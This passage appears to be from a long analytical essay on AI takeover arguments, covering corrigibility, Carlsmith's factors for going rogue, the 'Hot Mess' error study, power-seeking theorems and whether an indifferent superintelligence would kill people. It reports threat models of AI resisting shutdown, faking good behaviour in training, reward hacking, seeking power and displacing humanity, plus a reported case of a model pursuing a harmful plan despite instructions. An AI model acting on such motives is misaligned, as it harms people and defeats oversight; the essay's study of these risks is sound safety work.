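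One reader objected that, by this standard, there are no impossibility theorems about voting either, because those also rest on assumptions. Thornley replied that the post used earlier writers' definition of a coherence theorem. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online reference work, uses a looser definition, under which a coherence theorem shows that an agent must be consistent in some way or suffer some penalty. Theorems that fit this definition exist, but they don't show that every capable agent maximises expected utility.

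Even if they did, premise 4 wouldn't follow. An agent that cares only about the next ten minutes can satisfy all four conditions. So can one that cares, at each moment, only about not lying at that moment. Carlsmith notes that the theorems don't involve time, so an agent can satisfy them and still have a different utility function a minute later. Inconsistency may also do an agent very little harm. Someone who wants to succeed in life will usually gain more from a class in public speaking than from making their preferences consistent.

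Coherence arguments therefore add little to the case that a capable AI will have long-term goals. Customer demand is a better reason to expect them, and it creates a more practical problem. A system that must make money legally will make less than one that is allowed to break the law, so the harder it pursues profit, the more the law constrains it.

### Safe without good values

Carlsmith concedes that current methods can't produce what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one with values so good that people could let it shape the whole future without being able to correct it. But Carlsmith doesn't want one anyway. By the usual reasoning, even a system with perfect long-term values would take over, because it could do more good in charge.

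Carlsmith aims for something closer to a corrigible system, which follows instructions and accepts correction, retraining and shutdown. Its values don't need to be good enough to run the world, as long as it refuses every chance to do so. These refusals would depend on the kind of action rather than its outcome, so the theorem about objectives that score outcomes wouldn't apply to them. For example, an agent that is honest in this way won't tell a lie now, even if that would save it from telling five later.

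An AI can be obedient without pursuing distant outcomes. If it chooses each action only by whether that action follows its instructions, it has no reason to resist being switched off, and it shuts down when told to. An AI that tried to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist, because it can't follow any once it is off.

Carlsmith argues that errors that would ruin a sovereign AI can be tolerable in an AI's refusals. One system might care about honesty, and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training. The second might say odd things in unusual cases. But two honest people also disagree about some unusual cases, and we don't conclude that one of them is likely to commit fraud.

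Small errors in a concept matter more when a system maximises it than when the system uses it to sort things. An image classifier with a slightly wrong concept of a cat will still recognise most cats in new photographs. But if someone searches for the image it rates most catlike, the result may not look like a cat at all. A refusal is more like sorting, because the system checks whether an action is acceptable and then chooses among the acceptable ones on other grounds. Even a system that looked for the most "schmonest" action possible would have no obvious use for an army.

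Carlsmith objects that nobody has properly argued for the fragility of corrigibility, the claim that slightly wrong refusals would probably lead a system to seek power. Value fragility, the corresponding claim about long-term values, doesn't supply that argument, because it concerns what happens when a system maximises an outcome. This is a fair objection to the book's argument, but it doesn't show that refusals will hold. An instruction can stop working, as the reminder to leave other systems alone did with Claude Mythos 5 within three turns.

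### Four factors in a decision to go rogue

Whether a system goes rogue also depends on its alternatives. In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith separates four factors:

- **Satisfaction** is how good the best permitted option is, by the system's own standards.
- **Inhibition** is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.
- **Aversion to failure** is how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.
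- **Ambition** is how much it wants the power it would gain if it succeeded.

Carlsmith illustrates them with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she'll have to live abroad under a false name, so her ambition is how much she wants $10 million on those terms. Her inhibition is partly her dislike of lying and stealing.

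We can put invented numbers on this. Let her job be worth 20 to her, a successful theft 100 and a failed one −60, and let the lying and stealing cost her 25 whether or not she succeeds. If p is the chance of success, the theft is worth

100p − 60(1 − p) − 25

and she steals if the total is above 20. The table shows what happens when her situation changes.

| Situation | Chance of success | Inhibition | Value of the theft | Does she steal? |
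|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 50% | 25 | −5 | No |
| Better security | 10% | 25 | −69 | No |
| Hardly any security | 99% | 25 | 73 | Yes |
| Hardly any security, stronger conscience | 99% | 80 | 18 | No |
| Hardly any security, and a method she barely minds | 99% | 5 | 93 | Yes |

Her ambition is the same in every row. Better security and a stronger conscience both keep her honest, and a company would normally rely on some of each. Carlsmith thinks work on AI safety has paid too much attention to two extremes: making a system trustworthy with any amount of power, or making it harmless whatever its goals.

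The last row resembles the case Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. If a superintelligence could take over easily and in many different ways, it would have little reason to fear failure and could pick a way that its inhibitions allowed. Very little ambition would then be enough to motivate a takeover. With the numbers in that row, the employee would steal even if success were worth only 30 to her. Carlsmith accepts this reasoning but denies that every AI worth worrying about will be in that position, especially the moderately capable systems that could help with safety research. Much of the disagreement over premise 4 is therefore about how much power AI systems will have and how soon, as well as about their motives.

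### Where refusals could fail

The employee who finds a method she barely minds also illustrates what Carlsmith considers perhaps the most central difficulty. A system that is barred from one action may find a permitted route to the same forbidden end. If it won't lie, it could mislead people by choosing which truths to tell them. Longer lists of forbidden actions have the same weakness here as in the power-grid example, and a system with many ways to take over is likely to find one that nobody listed.

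Developers also have to decide how much weight a refusal should carry. If it carries too little, a big enough prize will outweigh it. But a system that gave honesty absolute priority would give up any amount of useful work to cut its chance of saying something false from two in a million to one in a million, and might stop answering questions altogether. Carlsmith therefore favours a large but finite weight, though a large enough prize could still outweigh it.

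It's also hard to check that refusals will hold when it matters. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the central problem as getting a system to behave well in new situations with no room for mistakes. Developers can't safely give a system a real chance to take over to see whether it declines. They have to train it where it can do no great harm, make sure it isn't faking good behaviour there, and learn enough about how its behaviour carries over to be confident about the dangerous cases. They also need instructions that rule out the right things, which Carlsmith expects to be the easiest part.

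Yudkowsky and Soares think the dangerous cases will be nothing like the training, because a superintelligence would constantly face new situations simply by being more intelligent and having more options. Carlsmith considers this plausible but not inevitable. Developers could limit capability increases to periods when the system has no opportunity to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it important work. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real tasks, so that a dangerous case would look no different from one they might check. Both ideas require patient developers, and the sampling works only if somebody can judge the work.

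Some designs have further problems. A system that won't lie might build another that does. A system that defers to people because it is unsure what they want has a reason to find out in ways they wouldn't like, such as scanning their brains, and it may stop deferring once it is sure.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, one reader argued that current training would produce a planner that aims at results, with a thin layer of rules around it. Such a planner would treat a possible order to stop as another obstacle to finishing its task. The reader would rather give the planner the goal of keeping a particular person in control. Obeying that person would then follow from the goal, which would remove the conflict between goal and rule. The reader thought a roughly correct version of this goal might be enough, because the system might then correct its own aim, but granted that training could still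 produce something else, such as a system that seeks reward.

Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange, smarter-than-human systems to refuse power. He hopes that less capable systems will help people find a better method before anyone has to take that risk.

### Whether failures follow a consistent goal

All of this assumes that a capable system will pursue something consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned that assumption, noting that humans, apparently the smartest animals, are often "a hot mess" of changing and self-defeating aims. An AI might likewise fail by acting senselessly rather than by skillfully pursuing the wrong goal.

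Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always outputs 110 has an average squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same error, but all of it comes from variance, because its average is correct. A model that alternates between 100 and 120 has an error of 200, half from bias and half from variance. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of error that comes from variance.

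The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about the models' own attitudes, such as their attitude to survival. On all of these tasks, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

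Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question, because hard questions take longer and produce more mistakes of every kind, which might have explained the result. Accuracy was about the same, but the errors in the long attempts were much less consistent. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts, but a system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

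As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent, but their errors on the hardest questions stayed about as inconsistent or became slightly more so. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. They interpret this as the networks learning the right target faster than they learn to head for it steadily.

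The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected that the share of a model's errors that are random does not show how much it errs. A model that almost never errs would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were random, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The post also argued that the small networks in the imitation experiment missed their target because they lacked ability, so their failures are not evidence about what a capable system would pursue. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. He still expects measured trends in errors to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

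The method could in principle reveal an unintended learned goal. The CoinRun agent often ran past the coin to the end of the level, and an agent that did so every time would show pure bias. But the test has to include situations where the learned goal and the intended one lead to different behavior. The tasks in this study mostly had set answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that their training objectives weren't seriously flawed. They worry that if an objective is flawed, the resulting bias would dominate as models improve. Their study therefore gives developers more reason to worry about reward hacking.

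The measure also compares separate attempts, while premise 4 is about persistence within a single attempt. In the Mythos 5 reruns with stronger signs that the target was real, the model went ahead about 45 per cent of the time. If we score going ahead as 1 and stopping as 0, with 0 as the right answer, variance accounts for 55 per cent of the error. The model's failures were therefore more random than systematic by this measure, even though it was pursuing a harmful plan each time it went ahead.

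The researchers did this work in the summer of 2025, so the models they tested are now old, and developers have strong commercial reasons to make newer ones more consistent over long tasks. If capable systems do remain erratic, they would be less likely to complete long harmful plans, but they would also be less reliable at refusing dangerous actions. A system that has a 95 per cent chance of sticking to its plan at each of 100 steps will finish the plan only about 0.6 per cent of the time. A system that refuses a dangerous action 999 times in 1,000 will take it about ten times in 10,000 opportunities.

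## What an indifferent AI would do to people

An erratic system might never finish a harmful plan. But even a steady system that is far more able than people and gives no weight to what happens to them wouldn't necessarily hurt anyone. An argument for Premise 5 must also explain why the system's plans would conflict with people's survival, and why people would lose.

### Means that serve most goals

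The usual reason is instrumental convergence, the idea from Yudkowsky's list that different goals call for the same means. An *instrumental goal* is something sought because it helps with other goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* summarises the two writers most associated with the idea. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI would want to survive, keep its existing desires, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever else it wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave a similar list that also included better technology.

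One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. There is always another digit, so more computers always help, and computers need matter and energy. The AI can't calculate if someone switches it off. Even without an instinct for survival or a love of power, it therefore has a reason to keep itself running and to remove anyone who might switch it off or use the same matter for something else.

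The argument is weaker for goals that a system can finish, because only an open-ended goal gives it a reason to acquire resources without limit. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the delivery. A finite task can still give a system a reason to do harm. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an assistant has to buy a great television at a great price, and deceiving the seller or exploiting a security flaw might help it do so.

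### From indifference to extinction

In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares assumes an AI with a goal of this kind and complete indifference to people. Living things contain energy, which is why animals eat them. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning all the living things on a square metre of ground yields about ten times the energy the ground receives from sunlight in a day, so all life on Earth would hold about ten days' worth of sunlight. The Sun offers far more energy, and a system that surrounded it with collectors would freeze Earth without attacking anyone.

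In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano described a less exotic danger, that industry growing as fast as possible would ruin the climate people depend on. He considered this more plausible and much more important. A rough calculation shows that heat alone could do it. People use about 20 trillion watts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If machines ran on nuclear fusion and energy use grew a thousandfold, the waste heat would add about a sixth to what Earth absorbs. That would warm the planet by roughly 10°C, before any knock-on effects. An industry that doubled every year would grow that much in ten years. An indifferent system would have no reason to stop until the heat began to damage its machines.

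Soares also argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. People alone might be too weak to threaten the first one, but a second superintelligence with different goals could threaten it. Soares thinks that killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building it.

This last argument is weaker for more capable systems. Another commenter replied that running several superintelligent guards for every person would take little energy compared with keeping that person alive. Christiano, too, thought that killing people to win a conflict made most sense for weaker systems. He was more worried about war between AI systems, in which a lead of a few days could be decisive and each side might seize whatever people were using. Soares doubted that such a war would last long, because he expected a single AI to gain an overwhelming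 advantage.

### Space, trade, cows and horses

Soares argues that an indifferent AI would use Earth's biosphere as long as doing so yielded more energy than it consumed, even though Earth is a tiny part of what a spacefaring system could use. In his view, access to asteroids and the Sun wouldn't lead it to leave people alone, because it could use the biosphere as well.

This reply works if the indifference is complete, but the motive it describes is small. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap to keep Earth warm and lose very little energy. Christiano guesses that an AI would gain at most about a billionth more resources by killing people.

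The system might instead trade with people. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 machine parts or clean 100 solar panels, while a person can make one part or clean one panel. The AI gives up ten parts for each panel it cleans, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person five parts for each panel the person cleans, both gain.

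The principle of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, but a powerful enough system could also take what it wants. Soares expects it to take people apart once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that works without payment. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. If the AI improves until it can clean 500 panels an hour, it gives up making only two parts for each panel it cleans, and it won't pay a person more than that. If an hour's work requires food worth three parts, the person can't live on the wage. People who still had farmland could feed themselves without the AI, so they would be in danger once it could outbid them for the land or seize it.

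Another objection is that people are far more powerful than cows and haven't wiped them out. Soares answers that people keep cows because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful, and that cow numbers may collapse if laboratory-grown meat succeeds. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car. Horses could still pull carts, but for most jobs their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them, and a completely indifferent AI would have no such reason to keep people.

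The comparison with horses isn't exact, because people own land, make laws and command armies, and horses never did. An AI would have to overcome these protections or persuade people to give them up. The table shows how much power each route to extinction requires.

| Why people die | What the AI must be able to do | Does it need overwhelming power? |
|---|---|---|
| It encloses the Sun | Build on the scale of the solar system | Yes |
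| Its industry ruins the climate | Keep expanding when people try to stop it | No, but people must be unable to stop it |
| It removes possible creators of a rival | Win a conflict with people | No, and the motive is weaker if it has such power |
| It replaces them as trading partners | Make something more useful from the same resources, and obtain those resources | Yes to take them by force, no if it can outbid people |

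All of these cases come down to one comparison. An indifferent system has a reason to get rid of people, or to let them die, if

g + r > u + k

where g is what it gains from their resources and from being free to pollute, r is the danger they pose to it, u is how useful they are, and k is the cost of getting them out of the way. As the system becomes more powerful, r, u and k all shrink towards zero, while g remains. At the extreme, even a small g is therefore enough. For a weaker system all four quantities matter, and people might be worth more to it alive.

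### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that most goals favour the same means, but did not prove it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this claim for an idealised agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward, and always follows the best possible plan. In their toy example, the agent can enter one of two rooms or a shutdown state that it can never leave. There are four places where it can stay forever, including shutdown.

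Suppose the agent cares only about which of these places it ends up in, and each has a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the four places. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so in the other 18, or three-quarters, the best plan avoids shutdown. In the theorems, "most" goals means most of the ways to assign any given set of rewards to the states.

Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments like this one, at least half of the shuffles favour avoiding shutdown. This is because, for every shuffle that makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another permanent place produces a shuffle that makes shutdown worse than that place. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the figure for the toy example to at least three-quarters. The share grows with the number of alternatives, and in the video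 game Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

The theorems also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total future reward from state s under the best plan, with later rewards discounted by the factor γ. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't change. The average is over possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward that state has. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to one other place has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

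Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal plans, which trained systems rarely find. They only conjectured that agents following such plans would gather resources at the expense of others. They also wrote that designers usually try to specify a good reward, so an arbitrary one may be a poor guide to the rewards used in practice, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power.

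### Why useful does not mean likely

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that predicting catastrophe requires a much stronger claim than that power is useful for many goals. Agents may not pursue power even if it is useful, and those that do may stop long before people permanently lose control of their future. They may also care about others' welfare, fairness and the rule of law, like people who want more money but don't rob banks.

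Concern for people's welfare would not restrain a completely indifferent system, so this part of the objection is really an objection to premise 3. Gallow makes a similar point that doesn't depend on scruples. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. An indifferent AI would also have to consider the time and risk involved in its plans, unless it was so powerful that they hardly mattered.

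Thorstad also objects that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, not seeking control over people. In the theorems' sense, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better placed to achieve its goals, which might be to save whales or benefit humanity.

Another objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can move around freely but never leave. If there are 97 permanent places in Dreamland and three outside, 97 per cent of the shuffles put the highest reward in Dreamland. By the theorems' reasoning, most agents would choose to go there. If that is right, developers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless. If a capable agent would instead see that all these states are much alike, counting states is little help in predicting what it will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown.

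Thorstad's last objection is that shuffling an agent's rewards doesn't show what the agent could easily have wanted. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two numbers were swapped. But nothing in that person's upbringing made the swap likely, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of options doesn't make it more likely. The attempt to predict a trained system's goals by counting the possible ones had the same problem, because which goals are likely depends on the training.

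### What random desires favour

Gallow tests the idea more generally by asking what a superintelligence called Sia would do if its desires were random. In any choice between two acts with different expected results, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. But three biases appear when Sia has more options or faces a series of choices.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act's expected utility is the sum of how much Sia wants each outcome times its probability. If Sia's desires for the outcomes are independent draws from one normal distribution, the spread of possible expected utilities is proportional to

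√(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where the p's are the probabilities of the outcomes. This is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.5 for four equally likely outcomes. An act with a wider spread is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. The effect can be modest: in Gallow's illustration with three acts, their chances of being chosen are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

Sia also tends to favour acts that allow more choices later. If one act leads to a single prize and another lets Sia pick from nine others, there is a 90 per cent chance that its favourite is among the nine. But this isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing offers more possible choices, so Sia is more likely to play.

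The remaining bias is towards a Sia keeping its current desires, at least in some decisions, because with different desires it would choose things it doesn't want now. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources and concludes that the three biases at best weakly support a prediction of catastrophe. The biases make some acts more likely than others, but those acts may still be unlikely. For example, a person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500 million than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

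This is a strong objection to arguments that assume nothing about what an AI wants, but it is much weaker against Soares, who assumes a goal that more resources can advance. Sia's desires are random, so Sia might love a world with three paperclips, hate one with four and love one with five. A system that always wants more paperclips has a clear use for more metal. But the case for catastrophe then depends on what training produces, and both Gallow and Thorstad think that only assumptions or evidence about real systems can settle that.

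### How much power and how much indifference

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea against Gallow and *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism. Tarsney agrees that it is often impossible to say which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the rest equally likely. The other lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and about 0.92 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets about 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second.

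The difficulty disappears with absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goals, an agent that maximises expected utility can't do better than absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects most such agents to find it tempting, unless they can already expect to do very well without it or seeking it has very large downsides. When an agent has many strong rivals, seeking power is risky, and the usefulness of power predicts much less about what the agent will do.

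So the prediction of catastrophe is strongest for a system that has an open-ended goal and could overpower people with little effort or risk. Uncontrolled industry on Earth could be enough, even if the system couldn't enclose the Sun. But people would have to be unable to stop it, and what it gained by removing them would have to outweigh both the effort and risk of doing so and any use it still had for them.

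The system must also be completely indifferent to people's survival, and it must have no strong aversion to seizing power or breaking the law, since any such concern might hold it back. Soares acknowledges that the argument from indifference doesn't by itself show that everyone will probably die, because that conclusion also requires that an AI be unlikely to care about people at all. Christiano estimates that an AI would gain so little by killing people that even a tiny preference for keeping them alive could save them.

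## How exact and how strong an AI's concern for people must be

Whether a faint concern for people would keep them alive depends on what exactly the AI is concerned about and how much weight it gives that concern. Yudkowsky has argued since 2009 that values very close to human ones could still produce a future worth almost nothing to people.

### A future without novelty

In a January 2009 essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities. He thought losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value.

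Boredom belongs on that list, even though it may seem out of place. A superintelligence that shared every human value except the desire for novelty would work out the best possible day, full of love, music and good company, and repeat it forever, because any different day would score lower. Each day would be wonderful, but most people would think the future as a whole a terrible waste. A simple rule in favour of variety wouldn't fix this, because people want variety in some things and not in others. Yudkowsky gives the example of breathing, which nobody would want to get bored with.

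The general argument is a case of extremal Goodhart. Two slightly different sets of values may match on nearly every situation people have been in but differ on many of the worlds a superintelligence could create. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument, we then can't infer anything about a world's score on the right values from its top score on the slightly wrong ones, so we should expect the world the superintelligence chooses to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter.

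Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect such a near miss. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the companion to their book, they write that engineers who could give an AI every human value but one could almost surely also keep it from acting until they had finished. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the book makes little use of the old fragility thesis because current methods are too crude to get that close to human values. He now expects an AI's values to look roughly right in training but, outside it, to be best satisfied by outcomes very different from what the developers hoped for.

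Yudkowsky and Soares don't think developers would have to list every human value. In principle, an AI could adopt the single goal of helping people achieve their aims, or the aims that wiser versions of them would have. This would still require the right concept of "people" and of their aims, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider far beyond current methods.

### Leaving out the nose

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that the novelty example shows less than it seems to, because removing a value completely is an odd test of fragility. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but systems that learn faces from photographs rarely leave out the nose. Almost none of the computer-generated faces Grace looked at had anything obviously wrong with them, though one was made of neon green goo. Someone writing down human values from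 memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but a system that learns from many examples tends to make smaller mistakes.

A simple calculation shows how much the size of the mistake matters. Suppose the value of a future is its joy multiplied by its novelty, and an AI divides a fixed amount of resources between the two. The AI gives novelty a weight of w, so it maximises

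joy × novelty^w

The right weight is 1, which leads to an even split.

| Weight on novelty | Resources spent on novelty | Value, compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 4% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

An AI that gives novelty no weight destroys everything of value, as Yudkowsky feared, but one that undervalues it by a fifth loses only about 1 per cent of that value. The scheduling assistant likewise did limited damage once it gave rest and friends even a tenth of their proper weight.

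The table assumes that the AI has the right concept of novelty and is wrong only about how important it is. If its concept counted any change as novelty, it could repeat the same day forever with different wallpaper, and giving novelty more weight wouldn't help. AI's success at generating faces is only partly reassuring here, because a face generator produces typical faces, whereas a superintelligence would look for whatever scored highest, like someone searching for the most catlike image.

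Grace also asks what a disastrous near miss would look like. An AI with a slightly different concept of justice, or one that valued satisfaction a little too much compared with joy, doesn't sound catastrophic. Grace's worse example is an AI that concludes from people's inaction that they want everything to stay as it is, and so crushes any attempt at improvement. Grace accepts that if an AI only pretended to have the intended values in training, its real values could be almost anything. But that would be a failure to teach the values at all, and wouldn't show that a near miss is fatal.

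### Whether people would fail the same test

The argument from extremal Goodhart applies to people as well as to AI. If a small difference in values is enough to ruin the future under extreme optimisation, then two friends who weigh freedom and equality slightly differently should each dread the world the other would create with unlimited power. Carlsmith notes that the argument applies even to one person at two different ages.

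Carlsmith doesn't treat this as a refutation. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd about people has to explain why AI is different. One possible explanation is that AIs differ psychologically from people much more than people differ from one another. Someone who accepts the conclusion about people should worry about powerful people as well as powerful AIs.

Grace describes human values as a region, because people would probably still disagree after any amount of reflection. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. An AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than some other person deciding the future. Nobody knows how close to human values an AI has to be. Carlsmith isn't sure that the characters today's AI systems present are far outside the human range, and thinks developers might bring them closer to some ideals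 of virtue than many people are.

Carlsmith has further doubts about the theory. Nobody has worked it out rigorously. It usually assumes a single optimiser with no rivals, and many people feel that a balance of power would help, though Carlsmith has yet to see a strong account of why. Some values are not fragile in this way. Any world without suffering, for example, will satisfy a system that mainly wants to prevent suffering. An AI could also be "nice", meaning that it cares somewhat about how things go by other people's standards, which would protect things its own values left out.

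That last possibility matters even to someone who accepts value fragility. Carlsmith grants value fragility for the sake of argument, but makes an exception for AIs that give non-trivial weight to a value that is exactly right. Christiano and Soares disagree, in part, about how small that weight could be.

### What sparing people would cost

In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us*, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. The main drawback of sparing them would be a delay, because the AI would have to expand slowly enough to keep Earth habitable. Christiano expected the delay to be more like a month than a year.

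By a rough calculation, a month's delay would reduce what the AI could reach by only about one part in 64 billion. A probe that left now at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies about 16 billion light-years away. Because the universe is expanding, each year of delay reduces that distance by about one light-year. A small reduction in a sphere's radius reduces its volume by about three times the same percentage, so a year's delay would reduce the volume the AI could reach by about one part in five billion, and a month's delay by a twelfth of that.

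A trillionth of the world's annual output is about $100. Christiano thought most societies would pay much more than that for goals they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI with messy preferences might similarly care a little about the civilisation that built it. Christiano thought the chance of this could be as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10 per cent.

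Whether such a faint preference would be enough depends on how the AI values additional resources. If each doubling of the resources for a goal is worth the same to it, it will give each goal a share equal to the goal's weight, so a goal with a weight of one billionth would get a billionth of the universe. But an AI that values every extra star equally would consider the total number of stars lost. If it could reach 20 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, it would lose about 30 billion stars by waiting a month, or roughly four for every person alive, so it would wait only if it valued each life more than that many stars.

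In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt gives other reasons why a faint preference might fail. One is impatience, since an AI that valued results 10 per cent less for each year it had to wait would count a month's delay as a loss of nearly 1 per cent. But an impatient AI would also be less interested in taking over and more interested in a deal with people.

Competition could also put an AI that spares people at a large disadvantage. If industry doubled every month, an AI that paused its growth for a month would end up half as big as a rival that didn't. An AI might also never get round to protecting people. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their main work, but thinks a very capable AI is unlikely to fail in this way.

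The resources an AI would need also depend on what it preserves. Greenblatt estimates that keeping Earth's environment intact would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boiled would take less, and storing them as digital copies of their brains might take only about a trillionth. An AI with a very faint concern for people might choose the shelter or the digital copies.

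An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if it expected someone else to reward it for doing so. For example, it might later meet aliens who wanted humanity to survive. Christiano also suggested that people could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won a conflict, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that thought it might be in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind. Soares agreed that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but found most arguments of this sort relatively implausible.

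### A small weight on the wrong thing

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who hope for a faint preference overlook how many different things it could be for. They doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from everything in its training data, but imagine one that does. This AI has millions or billions of preferences, including one for "free people getting what they want", and it spends a billionth of the universe on that one.

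An AI's concern for people could go wrong in many ways. The AI might grant every wish that fits within some budget of energy and matter, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. Or it might count nearly all living things equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

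Their point is that a partly right value is not the same as a fully right value with a low weight. Suppose an AI maximises

(1 − w) × A + w × H

where A stands for everything else it wants and H for how well things go by people's own standards. If H is exactly right, a small w can limit how much people get, but the AI will spend whatever it sets aside for them as they would want. If the AI has a distorted version of H, such as one that counts nematodes as people, a larger w only produces a bigger paradise for worms. For the same reason, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against assuming that an AI that behaves nicely 95 per cent of the time is 95 per cent nice and will leave people a decent share of the future.

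They also expect an AI's preferences to conflict. Even people who love nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or parasites that cause great pain. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to change people until it liked them better.

These examples are better evidence against a wonderful future than against survival. Several others on the list leave people alive but confined or living under bad rules. An AI also wouldn't need a complete theory of human welfare to avoid the worst cases. If it gave some weight to people's objections, it would find that nearly everyone objects to being killed or replaced by worms. But weighing objections gives less protection against gradual change, because people might agree to each of a hundred small alterations and end up as something they would have rejected at the start.

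### How many people a takeover would kill

In the same 2023 comment, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He thought an AI might not care about people at all and might kill them incidentally while gathering resources, but he considered three other causes of such deaths more likely.

The most likely cause of human deaths was a war between AI systems. A second was violence during the takeover. A fairly weak AI might threaten people to make them back down and then follow through, or it might kill them because it had no other way to be sure they were harmless. A third was that an AI might have preferences that conflict with human survival. It might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be too impatient to wait, or simply dislike people.

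A faint concern for people would do little to prevent deaths from most of these causes. An AI at war could risk defeat by sparing people, which would be a far greater loss than a billionth of its resources. A tiny preference for leaving people on Earth would not sway an AI that strongly wants the planet for itself. Greenblatt makes the same point about killings during a takeover and about AIs that actively want to kill or alter people, and thinks only a strong concern would greatly reduce the deaths.

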